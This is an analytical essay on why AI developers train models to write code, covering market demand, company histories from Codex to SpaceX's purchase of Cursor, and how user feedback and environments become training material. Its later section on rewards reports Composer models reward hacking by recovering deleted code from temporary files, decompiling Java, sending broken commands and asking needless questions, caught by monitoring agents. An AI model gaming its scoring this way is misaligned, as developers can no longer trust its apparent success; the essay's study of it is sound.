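The timing of an AI developer's decisions offers some evidence of why it trains models to code. A developer that wants coding skill mainly for its own research should start training for it before customers pay much, and should continue if sales fall. But companies also prepare for markets they expect. Acemoglu and Linn found signs that introductions of the most original drugs, those with an active ingredient new to the American market, responded most to market size five years ahead. Since drugs took 10 to 15 years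 to develop, companies seemed to be responding to changes 10 to 20 years away. Training that precedes revenue could therefore reflect either expected sales or the developer's own needs. A developer's response to a surprise, such as an unexpectedly popular product or the sudden loss of a large customer, is more informative.

Comparing companies helps test for market pull because companies with similar training methods can earn very different amounts from code. Anthropic depends more on coding income than OpenAI does, so if market pull shapes training, Anthropic should focus more on code, provided that both companies value coding equally for their own research. But a company whose models were already better at code would attract more programmers, so its revenue would be a result of its earlier training decisions as well as a possible cause of later ones.

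Coding assistants have no obvious equivalent of an ageing population to solve this problem. One candidate is the number of people who used each programming language before coding assistants existed. If demand guides training, models should improve most in the languages with the most users. But those languages also tend to have the most public code to train on, so demand and ease of training would rise together.

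Another comparison is with mathematics, which brings in much less revenue than code, although a program can check many of the answers in both. If models improved equally fast at both, ease of training and research value might be enough to explain the progress in code. Customers also pay for legal drafting, but a program cannot easily score it, so strong progress there would be harder to attribute to ease of training.

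### Where the model is too simple

The model assigns every unit of effort to one skill, but much of pretraining improves many skills at once. Suppose 60 of the 100 units go to shared pretraining and the developer can divide only the other 40. Doubling the value of coding then raises the effort devoted to coding alone from 20 units to 32, instead of from 50 to 80. Scherer had the same problem with patents and left out about 34% of his sample because those inventions had uses too broad to assign to particular industries. Pretraining can still favor coding, though, because a developer can choose how much code to include, as Cursor did for Composer 2.

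Research can also produce something the company wasn't looking for. Acemoglu and Linn give the example of Viagra, which came out of research on high blood pressure and angina. In an earlier version of their paper, they showed that their main results hold even when much research leads to unintended drugs. Training an AI system in one skill may similarly improve another, in which case the value of training for code includes gains that the economic model leaves out.

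Investors' money can replace revenue. The companies Schmookler described financed research from sales, so a fall in sales would reduce their research budgets. An AI developer can spend investors' money on coding ability for years before customers pay for it. M_i should therefore stand for the demand the developer expects, which may be far above current sales. Some investors may provide money because they expect programmers to pay for coding agents, which is still market pull. Others may be betting on automated AI research, in which case their money supports the developer's own use of coding skill.

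Finally, effort includes staff, data and experiments as well as computing power, and a company may divide each of these differently among skills. It could assign many of its engineers to building coding tasks while using most of its computing power for general pretraining. Scherer's data show a similar mismatch. Car makers spent an average of $3.55 million on research and development for each patent, compared with $588,000 across all the companies in his sample, because much of their work went into styling and testing car models. Counting only patents would therefore greatly underestimate car makers' research spending.

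## Whether company decisions came before or after the revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning models for programmers in 2021, when coding assistants earned almost nothing, so existing sales cannot explain those plans. Sales could explain SpaceX's agreement to buy Cursor for $60 billion in 2026, when coding assistants were earning billions.

### OpenAI's first Codex model

OpenAI's work on code began after its general model, GPT-3, proved able to write very simple programs from short descriptions, although OpenAI had not trained it to do so. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) describes how the first Codex models were then trained on Python files from 54 million public GitHub projects and given 164 short programming problems, each with its own tests. The largest model solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. With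 100 attempts at each problem, Codex solved about 70%.

This history fits technology push, since the researchers noticed an ability, had plenty of public code to improve it with, and could measure progress by running tests. But OpenAI also had a likely customer in Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in the company in 2019 and owned GitHub. GitHub opened the Copilot preview about a week before Chen and colleagues published their paper, so the two companies must have had a product in mind while the research was under way. They did not charge for Copilot until June 2022, so Codex came before the revenue, but the companies already hoped for revenue while Codex was being developed.

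OpenAI did not maintain a separate line of code models after that. In March 2023 it announced that it would end general access to Codex through its API and pointed programmers to its chat models, which could also write code. It brought the name back in April 2025 for a terminal agent, two months after Anthropic released the preview of Claude Code. Two months is too short to train a new model from scratch, so OpenAI must have begun the underlying work earlier, but the timing of the product looks more like a response to a competitor.

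### Anthropic's roadmap of July 2021

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote a plan called *Concise Research Roadmap* when the company was about six months old and had raised $124 million. The three- or four-page document became public through a copyright lawsuit. *5 年前的机密文档被泄露*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, describes the plan and the comments that Kaplan's colleagues added.

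According to the article, the team expected to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, with a large generative model that had a long memory. They would refine the model through reinforcement learning, using both automated rewards and human feedback. They chose to test this approach first with a conversational assistant for software engineers. The assistant would write functions, find bugs, design interfaces between programs and discuss good engineering practice, and would eventually work at the level of a colleague on a software team.

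Anthropic's plan called for training data covering the whole process of making software, including code changes, pull requests, debugging records and the results of running programs. It also included research on reinforcement learning for tool use. One of the first tasks was print debugging, in which a programmer adds lines that display a program's internal values as it runs. The researchers wanted to know whether, for the same computing power, a model would improve more by practising with tools than by copying examples.

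Kaplan's colleagues disagreed about whether to aim for the best possible coding assistant or for a demonstration that models could use tools. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, settled on the demonstration in the short term and the coding assistant in the long term. Tom Brown, another founder, called browsing a codebase a simple and valuable place to start. Nelson Elhage, a researcher, expected users to value a feature that found where a project defined its data types.

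These comments suggest two reasons for choosing code: it was a good test of the research method, and people would find the result useful. In 雷峰网's account, nobody proposes using the assistant to speed up Anthropic's own AI research. The founders may have thought this too obvious to write down, since a tireless software engineer would help any company that builds AI systems. Still, the roadmap is weaker evidence for that motive than its early date might suggest.

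The document can also look more prophetic than it was. 雷峰网 credits Anthropic with delivering on every branch of the plan, but the plan covered computer chips, long documents, the inner workings of models, the security of model weights and the effects of AI on society. Many items on a list that broad were bound to prove right. Mowery and Rosenberg's objection to studying only successful inventions applies here, because nobody is circulating the 2021 roadmaps of AI companies that failed. The coding assistant is better evidence than most of the list because the team singled it out as the first test and Amodei made it the long-term goal.

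Amodei also suggested a similar assistant for editing documents, which he thought would have many uses and could share much of the same infrastructure. Amanda Askell, who worked on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), warned that if Anthropic improved its models' coding abilities but studied their behaviour only in ordinary language, the two lines of work would diverge. Both comments suggest that code was already likely to take up a large part of the company's research.

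Still, Anthropic took a long time to act on the plan. It offered the first Claude model to business partners in March 2023 and promoted it mainly for handling long texts and for safety. It previewed Claude Code in February 2025, 43 months after the roadmap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* indicates that the company got little coding help from its own models in the meantime. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, and Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before the preview. If Anthropic pursued coding skill for its own use in those years, it was investing in a future benefit.

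### How Claude Code became a product

Claude Code began by accident rather than as an attempt to carry out the roadmap. ZenML, a software company that publishes case studies, traces it to a September 2024 experiment by Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny, who built a simple chat program in the terminal to learn how Anthropic's API worked. In an interview, *Claude Code: Anthropic's CLI Agent*, Cherny recalls using an early version to find out what music was playing and to explain what was on the screen. The program became useful every day once it could run commands and write code.

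Cherny gave Claude Code to a small team and then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. *How Claude Code is built* (2025) reports that about 20% of the engineering department used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth. The company then debated whether to release the tool or keep it for internal use, which suggests that sales were not its only concern. A tool that speeds up a company's own engineers gives it a bigger advantage when competitors lack the tool. By releasing Claude Code, Anthropic gave up some of that advantage to gain customers.

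This origin is better evidence for the own-use explanation than the roadmap is. Anthropic's staff were the first users, and their enthusiasm persuaded Cherny that people outside the company would want the tool too. They remain heavy users. A member of the product team told Willison that 65% of the pull requests Anthropic's product engineers merge come from the internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that takes assignments in a team's chat channel.

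Anthropic released Claude Code before the product had any revenue, but programmers were already paying for Copilot and Cursor. Cursor paid Anthropic to use its models, so Anthropic could see the demand in its own accounts.

Anthropic added staff to Claude Code as the product grew. Cherny worked alone until November 2024, when Sid Bidasaria joined. By July 2025, when the product's estimated run-rate was $0.4 billion, the team had about ten engineers. It later added product managers, designers and data scientists, and it was still hiring in September. That order suggests Anthropic put more people on Claude Code because customers wanted it. However, ten engineers were a small part of the company, and they built the product around the model. Anthropic has not published how many people and computers it used to train the model itself for code.

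One design decision suggests that Anthropic was already training its models to be better at software engineering. According to ZenML, the team built Claude Code for the models it expected to have six months later, and kept the surrounding software to a minimum because each new model would make some of it unnecessary. That approach makes sense only if the team was confident that the models would keep improving at software engineering, whatever Claude Code earned.

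### Why Cursor began training its own models

Cursor is a useful comparison because its only business was selling a coding assistant. Anthropic and OpenAI might train models to code in order to speed up their research on general AI, but Cursor did no such research. For most of its history it relied on other companies' models.

Claude Code upset this arrangement by making Anthropic, one of Cursor's main suppliers, a competitor. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* reports that Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model a priority. Cursor released its first coding agent model, Composer, in late 2025. For the next version, Composer 1.5, it increased the scale of reinforcement learning more than twentyfold.

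This is close to the kind of surprise that helps separate market pull from other causes. Competition for paying programmers explains why Cursor made its own model a priority when it did, whereas ease of training does not, because code had been easy to test for years. Cost was another reason, since a company that owns its model does not have to pay a competitor for each token. Cursor advertised Composer 2 as matching the best models at a fraction of the price. So the market pull was partly demand for cheaper coding, which a company can meet without making its models more skilful than the best available.

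Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's published model, so customer demand at first shaped only the later stages of training. Acemoglu and Linn's results on drugs had suggested this might happen. Cursor needed far more computing power than it had to train a model from scratch. In April 2026, the company wrote that it wanted to go much further but was "bottlenecked by compute".

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

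SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had the computing power and wanted a better coding model. In February 2026 it had absorbed his AI company, xAI, along with xAI's Grok models and a group of data centres called Colossus. Dina (2026) explains in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* that Grok lagged behind the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, especially at writing code.

The American Bazaar reports that two of Cursor's most senior engineering leaders, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, left for xAI in February and reported directly to Musk. According to press reports in April, xAI was renting Cursor tens of thousands of chips to train its newest model. At the same time, Cursor was in talks to raise $2 billion from investors at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential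 $60B acquisition* (2026).

On 21 April, SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor under which it could either buy the company for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the joint work. Buying Cursor would therefore cost $50 billion more than not buying it. Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor*, describes the immediate agreement as a $10 billion collaboration on AI for "coding and knowledge work", with the purchase as a possible later step.

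In a later announcement, quoted in PulseAugur's *Completely New Cursor Model with SpaceX Coming Soon*, Cursor described a much larger model that it and SpaceX were training from scratch with ten times as much total computing power. If they carried out that plan, demand for coding assistants had begun to affect pretraining, the most general stage of model development.

On 16 June, a few days after listing its shares on the stock market, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor. It would pay $60 billion entirely in shares, valued at their average price over the seven trading days before the deal closed. At an average price of $100, Cursor's owners would receive 600 million shares, but at $200 they would receive only 300 million. The rise in SpaceX's value therefore made the purchase cheaper for its existing shareholders. Sacra estimates that $60 billion was about 5% of the company's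 value when it announced the option and about 2% after it had decided to buy.

The purchase closed on 14 August. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), citing SpaceX's financial filings, reports that Cursor brought in $608 million from then through September, an annual rate of about $4.6 billion. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build in November and gave its own terminal agent the same name. The new terminal version can import settings from Claude Code and continue past sessions from Claude Code and Codex, which makes it easier to win over those products' customers.

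SpaceX also used the product to develop the product itself. By the company's account, a small team working with several agents rewrote the window for managing agents in weeks, a job it had expected to take months. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, sees checking the agents' work as the growing bottleneck. The rewrite was ordinary product engineering, so it is not evidence that SpaceX was using the agents for AI research.

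The terminal tool still offers models from Anthropic and Google, as well as several with published weights, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI had planned to cut off access to its models on 12 November but extended the deadline without setting a new date. As long as customers prefer other developers' models, SpaceX has to share its coding revenue with competitors and could lose a supplier at any time, which gives it two reasons to train a better coding model of its own.

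### What SpaceX was paying for

The purchase is strong evidence that the coding market influenced at least one large AI developer. SpaceX made its offer when Cursor and Claude Code already had run-rates in the billions. It described Cursor's contribution as "product and distribution to expert software engineers", which means a way to reach customers. If SpaceX had wanted coding skill only for its own researchers, it could have kept hiring Cursor's engineers and training models with them without buying the business.

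Another possible reason for buying the whole company is its data. Sacra argues that to build a competitive model, xAI needed Cursor's records of how programmers edit code and which suggestions they accept. Those records would be just as useful for a model that SpaceX intended to use internally. But Cursor has them only because so many programmers use its product, so this motive also depends on the market having grown first.

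The consultancy IDC (2026) says a specialist has an advantage in this kind of training. In the later stages, improving a model in one area can make it worse in others. A company that sells a general chatbot has to protect the model's other abilities, while Cursor could push Composer as far toward coding as its methods allowed. Before the deal closed, IDC forecast that general developers would find the combination of that focus and Colossus hard to match. Because a shift toward coding can weaken a model in other areas, a developer needs a reason to make it, and revenue from programmers provides one.

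xAI is also a rough test of the rival explanations. It could score code automatically, just as Anthropic and OpenAI could, and it had the same reasons to want help with AI research. If those conditions were enough, xAI should have been competitive at coding without a push from the market. Instead, it was behind when it turned to Cursor. That does not mean it had ignored code, since it had released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in August 2025. It may have tried as hard as its rivals and done worse. The comparison therefore says more about why SpaceX increased its spending than about why xAI first trained models to code.

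### What the companies say they want

OpenAI announced its interest in automated research well before it sold a coding agent. In July 2023 it started a four-year project to build what it called a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team the following year. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave new dates for an automated "research intern" (by September 2026) and a full AI researcher (by March 2028).

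Those goals require a model that can write and run code, so OpenAI has a reason to train for coding apart from programmers' subscriptions. The 2023 project is the better evidence of an independent motive, because coding agents had no market at the time. By October 2025 OpenAI was selling Codex and competing with Claude Code, and a public promise of automated research could also attract investors and staff. OpenAI did not say in either announcement how much of its training for code was for its own researchers.

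Anthropic gave the same ambition a commercial purpose in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

A prospectus is written for investors, which affects both parts of the statement. A plan for AI that improves itself helps to justify a very high share price. The warning about rivals is partly legal protection, since American companies list many risks so that shareholders cannot later claim they weren't warned. But companies can also be sued for misleading investors, so it is risky for them to describe a core plan they do not have. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic otherwise tries to sound as much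 like a normal company as possible and plays down the dangers of AI. Mentioning recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, works against that effort. Its inclusion in the filing is therefore reasonable evidence that the motive was real by October 2026, though it cannot show what Anthropic wanted in 2021.

The prospectus also makes it harder to treat own use and market pull as competing explanations. If Anthropic needs AI-built AI to stay ahead of its competitors, then part of automated research's value to the company comes from the customers it hopes to keep. In the training-budget model, V, the value of coding skill to the developer's own research, would then depend partly on expected sales. But those sales need not be of coding assistants, since the developer might sell a better model to lawyers or drug companies.

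### Early intent and later scale

Set beside the state of the market at the time, the main decisions fall into two groups.

| Date | Decision | Market for coding assistants at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | OpenAI trains Codex | Copilot a free preview, not on sale until June 2022 |
| July 2021 | Anthropic makes a coding assistant its long-term goal | Anthropic has no product of any kind |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases the Claude Code preview | Cursor at a run-rate of about $100 million |
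| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Cursor trains its Composer models | Claude Code at about $1.1 billion by the end of 2025 |
| April to August 2026 | SpaceX trains models with Cursor and buys it | Cursor at $2 billion in February and about $4 billion by June |

Revenue cannot have been the first cause, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to work on code in 2021, before they could earn anything from it. Their reasons included curiosity about what models could do and the hope of a useful product. Schmookler made a similar exception for the inventions that founded the railways, though he found that later railway inventions rose and fell with investment.

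Revenue could have had the same effect on coding models. Suppose that, in the training-budget model with b again at 0.5, a developer divides its effort between coding and writing. At first, customers pay nothing for coding, but the developer values it at 1 for its own research. Writing is worth 1 to customers and nothing to the developer's research, so each skill gets half the effort. If customers later come to value coding at 2, its total value rises to 3 and it gets 90% of the effort. The developer intended from the beginning to train for code for its own research, but customer demand still caused most of the later increase.

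It is hard to tell from dates alone whether this happened at Anthropic or OpenAI. A date shows when a company made a decision but not how much effort went into it, and neither company has published what share of its computing power it devoted to code each year. Both also improved their models at many other things over the same period. The growth of the Claude Code team fits market pull, but a company would add people to any product that was selling well, and could do so without changing how it trained its models.

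The evidence that decisions followed revenue is stronger for Cursor and SpaceX. Cursor made its own models a priority when a competitor threatened its sales, and SpaceX committed $60 billion after demand for coding assistants was established. Both faced a loss or lack of customers while the overall market was growing. Nobody has yet seen how an AI developer responds when programmers spend less on coding assistants, which would be the clearest test of whether it wants coding skill for reasons other than revenue.

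Revenue also affects the developers that started early, because it helps pay for their computing. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand at the time of its prospectus, by Mowshowitz's count, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Its cash would cover about a sixth of that, and most of the rest will have to come from customers or from investors who expect customers to pay later. Coding is probably Anthropic's largest source of income, so even if the company wanted to build a software engineer's assistant from the start, programmers' spending helps determine how much computing power it can afford to train one.

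## How paid coding use becomes training material

Customers' payments help AI developers buy computing power, but developers also need tasks for the model to practise on and a way to score its attempts. Paying users supply some of this material through their complaints and the suggestions they keep or reject. Developers get the rest from public code and specialist suppliers.

### From complaints to tests

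After Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, users complained that it was bad at following instructions. Dianne Penn, the company's first technical product manager, recalls in *Anthropic’s first technical PM on token maxing, the jagged edge* (Lenny's Podcast, 2026) that she asked them exactly what they had typed and how Claude had replied. About 80% of these complaints arose because Claude did not write valid JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. 华尔街见闻 explains that a missing bracket hardly matters in a chat but can make another program reject the whole message. An agent that sends instructions to its tools in this format would fail at the first step.

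Penn's team gathered 30 to 40 examples of the failure and wrote down the correct output for each. Anthropic then ran this set of tests, known as an eval, on each new version of Claude. Penn says the pass rate is now between 99.9% and 100%.

An eval only measures a fault, so researchers still have to diagnose it precisely and find training that removes it. If a user reports that Claude made something up, for example, Claude may have failed to search for the answer, or found the right document and taken the wrong fact from it. Those faults need different training. Anthropic now receives more feedback than its staff can read, so they have Claude sort it into recurring problems and then decide which ones justify the cost of training.

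The JSON case shows that a few dozen examples can be enough to set a training target. Anthropic therefore didn't need a large coding business to learn from complaints, and in 2023 it didn't have one. The people who complained were probably building software on Claude, since few others need JSON, but they weren't necessarily using Claude to write code.

Penn's other example is closer to market pull. In late 2023, users began asking Claude for long pieces of code instead of short completions, and Anthropic made writing longer code a training goal for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. Penn describes this as a relatively small change to training that helped attract early developers. Anthropic had planned a coding assistant since 2021, so these users influenced which coding skills the company worked on and when, but not its original decision to work on code.

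Other products can influence training in the same way. In *70%项目注定被砍？*, 李 relays an interview with Ben Mann, who runs Anthropic's experimental products group. The group pressed researchers to improve audio models' understanding of Amharic, an Ethiopian language, and its work on a design tool made the researchers more interested in visual output.

### Learning when to suggest code

Users complain only occasionally, but a code editor can record their reaction to every suggestion. Cursor's completion model, Tab, runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. By September 2025 it was handling more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor used programmers' reactions to reduce distracting suggestions.

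GitHub Copilot dealt with the same problem in 2022 by adding a separate filter. The filter used 11 pieces of information, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold some suggestions.

Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

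0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At a 40% chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns 0.15 on average. At 10%, it loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

The training method requires user reactions to the current model's suggestions, so each time Cursor adjusts the model, it has to release the new version and collect more reactions. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours. According to Cursor, most other developers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label examples, and released new models only every few months.

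The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of 79 from the new one and reject 49 instead of 70. The training made Tab less annoying, but these figures are only weak evidence that it became better at programming. The accepted suggestions may also have been longer or more useful, which the count doesn't measure.

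GitHub uses a somewhat stricter measure that includes whether programmers keep the code they accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model produced 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

### Training an agent on live use

A programmer may accept part of an agent's work, rewrite another part and then ask for something else, so a single yes or no isn't enough to score it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how Cursor trains its agent model, Composer, on this kind of response:

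1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to users and collects billions of tokens from their sessions.
2. It converts their responses into rewards. Signs of success include code that stays in the project, while a follow-up message expressing dissatisfaction is a sign of failure.
3. It adjusts the model's weights according to those rewards.
4. It runs the new version through a set of coding tests to check that nothing important has become worse.
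5. If the results are good, it releases that version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. Live training increased the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%, and cut response delays by 10.3%.

Those are modest improvements, and Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated environments. It adds live use mainly because it can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than the programmer. Real users change their minds and give vague instructions, which a test file doesn't reproduce. Individual reactions are also inconsistent, so each update needs a large batch of them. Cursor therefore benefits from having many users, whereas Anthropic's 30 to 40 JSON examples didn't require a large user base.

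### From a code repository to a training task

Most practice tasks for coding agents start with an existing project. The Qwen Team's pipeline, for example, restores software to its state before a bug was fixed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes another method, feature deletion, which doesn't need a past bug report.

A hypothetical online shop has 500 tests, 12 of which check that discount codes work. An agent removes the discount feature without breaking the rest of the shop, so those 12 tests fail and the other 488 still pass. The training task is to rebuild the feature. The model receives the damaged project and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands.

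The model makes 64 separate attempts, each on a fresh copy of the project. A program then runs the 500 tests on each attempt and scores it 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no credit for a change that restores discounts but breaks the checkout. If two attempts succeed, the average score is about 0.03. Both successes score far above that, so the training program strongly reinforces the steps that led to them.

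The number of attempts matters because a model often fails every attempt at a hard task. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task, eight attempts have only a 15% chance of including a success. With 64 attempts, that rises to 73%. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training environments, for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solved at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time.

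During training, Composer 2.5 began solving most of its tasks, so Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. Feature deletion makes this possible because one well-tested project can supply many tasks.

Cursor's product also helped it build the infrastructure for this training. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that training environments must closely resemble a user's computer, partly because a model can sometimes tell when its environment is artificial. A conference write-up by AI Engineer notes that Cursor developed its training system alongside Cloud Agents, a product that also loads a customer's code onto a remote computer for an agent to work on. Some of the engineering could therefore serve both customers and training.

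### Buying environments

AI developers also buy tasks from outside companies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave these typical prices:

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A working copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
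| A detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract for three months | hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars |

SemiAnalysis puts the price of a simple website copy at $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train an agent that uses the web. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million. Buyers pay about four or five times as much for exclusive use of a task or environment as they do when the supplier can also sell it to competitors.

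Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report by The Information that Barber and Denain cite. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, though Anthropic also uses environments for work other than coding. The sum is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development.

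They also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a startup that sells environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing to train on each task. A $200 task would account for only 8% of the combined cost, and a faulty one would waste twelve times its price in computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* therefore argues that developers should buy fewer, better tasks. Mechanize would benefit if developers took that advice, but the arithmetic holds for any buyer if the estimate is roughly right.

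Some developers make their own environments, which avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and lets them keep their training priorities secret. Companies with a coding product can also turn what they know about users' work into tasks, which is one of Cursor's advantages over suppliers.

### Whose code the companies may train on

The companies' data terms limit how much they can learn from their customers. The companies behind all three major coding assistants may train on data from some accounts, but they exclude others by default.

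| Product | Data available for training | Excluded by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Free, Pro and Max accounts with the training setting on | Team and Enterprise plans, the API and sales through cloud companies |
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro and Pro+ accounts that have not opted out | Business and Enterprise plans |
| Cursor | Accounts with Privacy Mode off | Accounts with Privacy Mode on |

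Anthropic's *Data usage* sets out the terms for Claude Code. Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they opted in. Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the company reversed this default from 25 September 2025, so users now have to opt out. Anthropic keeps data for up to five years if users allow training and normally for 30 days if they don't.

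GitHub made a similar change on 24 April 2026. GitHub may now train on individual users' prompts, the code around their cursor, the suggestions they accept or modify, and the way they move through a project. It does not train on code that is merely stored in a private repository, but it may train on code that Copilot processes while someone works on that repository. GitHub can share the data with its owner, Microsoft, but not with outside model developers.

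Whether Cursor may train on customers' data depends on their privacy setting. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to train on their code, prompts and editing actions. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, found the same rule in the version dated 3 September 2026. According to a guide by the consultancy Equal Experts, which refers to Cursor's 2024 privacy policy, Privacy Mode is on automatically for business accounts, but individuals must turn it on themselves.

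These exclusions cover most of Anthropic's revenue. Consumer subscriptions bring in at most about a fifth of it, not counting any extra usage that subscribers buy. Consumers may account for a larger share of usage than of revenue, because someone on a flat monthly fee can use far more tokens per dollar than a company that pays per token. Still, the customers who spend the most generally provide the least training material.

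Companies can choose to let Anthropic train on their Claude Code sessions by joining its Development Partner Program, but customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service cannot join. Anthropic may also train on material that business users explicitly submit as feedback, such as a conversation they rate with a thumbs up or down. If a business customer describes a fault in general terms, Anthropic can write its own example without using the customer's code.

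Some business customers want even less of their data to leave their control. In November 2026, Anthropic began letting them keep prompts and responses for its Mythos and Fable models on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). The change concerned storage, since Anthropic already excluded their data from training.

Cursor's case shows why customers may worry. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry in the weeks before SpaceX launched a personal agent that Cursor had helped build. An inquiry doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that in August 2026 Cursor also turned on a new code-hosting service by default for paid plans without publishing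 data terms for it.

When one company sells another's model, the terms can also leave the model's developer with revenue but no training data. Cursor's agreements stop its model suppliers from storing or training on the data of customers who use Privacy Mode, so Anthropic gets no training material when such a customer chooses Claude. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may share prompts with the supplier whose model the customer selected, though not for accounts opened before 15 October 2025. A developer that wants data as well as revenue therefore has a reason to sell its own coding assistant.

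### Where the reward goes wrong

Models often find ways to raise their training score without doing better work, which developers call reward hacking. For instance, if a task comes from a project's history, the model may look up the later change that contains the answer. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment.

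Composer 2.5 found less obvious shortcuts in its feature-deletion tasks. In one, it recovered the definition of a deleted function from a temporary file that a Python tool had left behind. In another, it reconstructed a missing interface by translating compiled Java code back into readable form. Both shortcuts required technical skill, but not the skill the tasks were meant to train. Cursor caught them by having other agents monitor the training.

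Models trained on live use can also exploit flaws in the scoring. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer had sent an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid negative scores by sending broken commands when it was likely to fail. Later, it began asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code it never wrote. Cursor corrected the scoring in both cases.

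Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that models have a harder time getting away with cheating in live use because users notice when their work isn't getting done. That helps only if users' displeasure lowers the model's score. Users' reactions had not corrected Composer's habit of asking unnecessary questions, which Cursor discovered by monitoring how often the model edited code.

Even honest user feedback favours qualities that people can see quickly. A programmer notices at once that a response is slow, but may not discover for months that the code is hard to maintain. Tests can also miss such problems. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests while only some make good design choices.

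Users may also prefer an agent that agrees with them. Penn argues that Claude is more useful when it challenges poorly formed ideas, but a programmer may respond with annoyance when told that a plan is flawed. If the training program counts that response as dissatisfaction, it will discourage good advice. Tracking whether programmers keep the code helps somewhat, but they can keep bad code because the agent never objected to it.

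Short tasks are also overrepresented in user reactions. In March 2026, most Composer sessions were still short enough for Cursor to receive a reaction within an hour of an edit. Suppose users give an agent 95 five-minute tasks and five four-hour tasks. The short tasks supply 95% of the reactions but 28% of the working time. If each reaction counts equally, training will mostly improve the agent on short tasks, while AI research often requires an agent to work for hours or days. A developer can give long tasks more weight, but it will still have fewer of them to learn from.

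Long tasks are also harder to score, because an agent may take hundreds of steps and the final result gives little indication of which ones were mistakes. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at particular steps. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a hint listing the available tools and calculated how the hint would have changed the model's next action. It then trained the model to act more like that without the hint. This corrects specific errors, but a person or program still has to recognise them.

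### What would remain without paying customers

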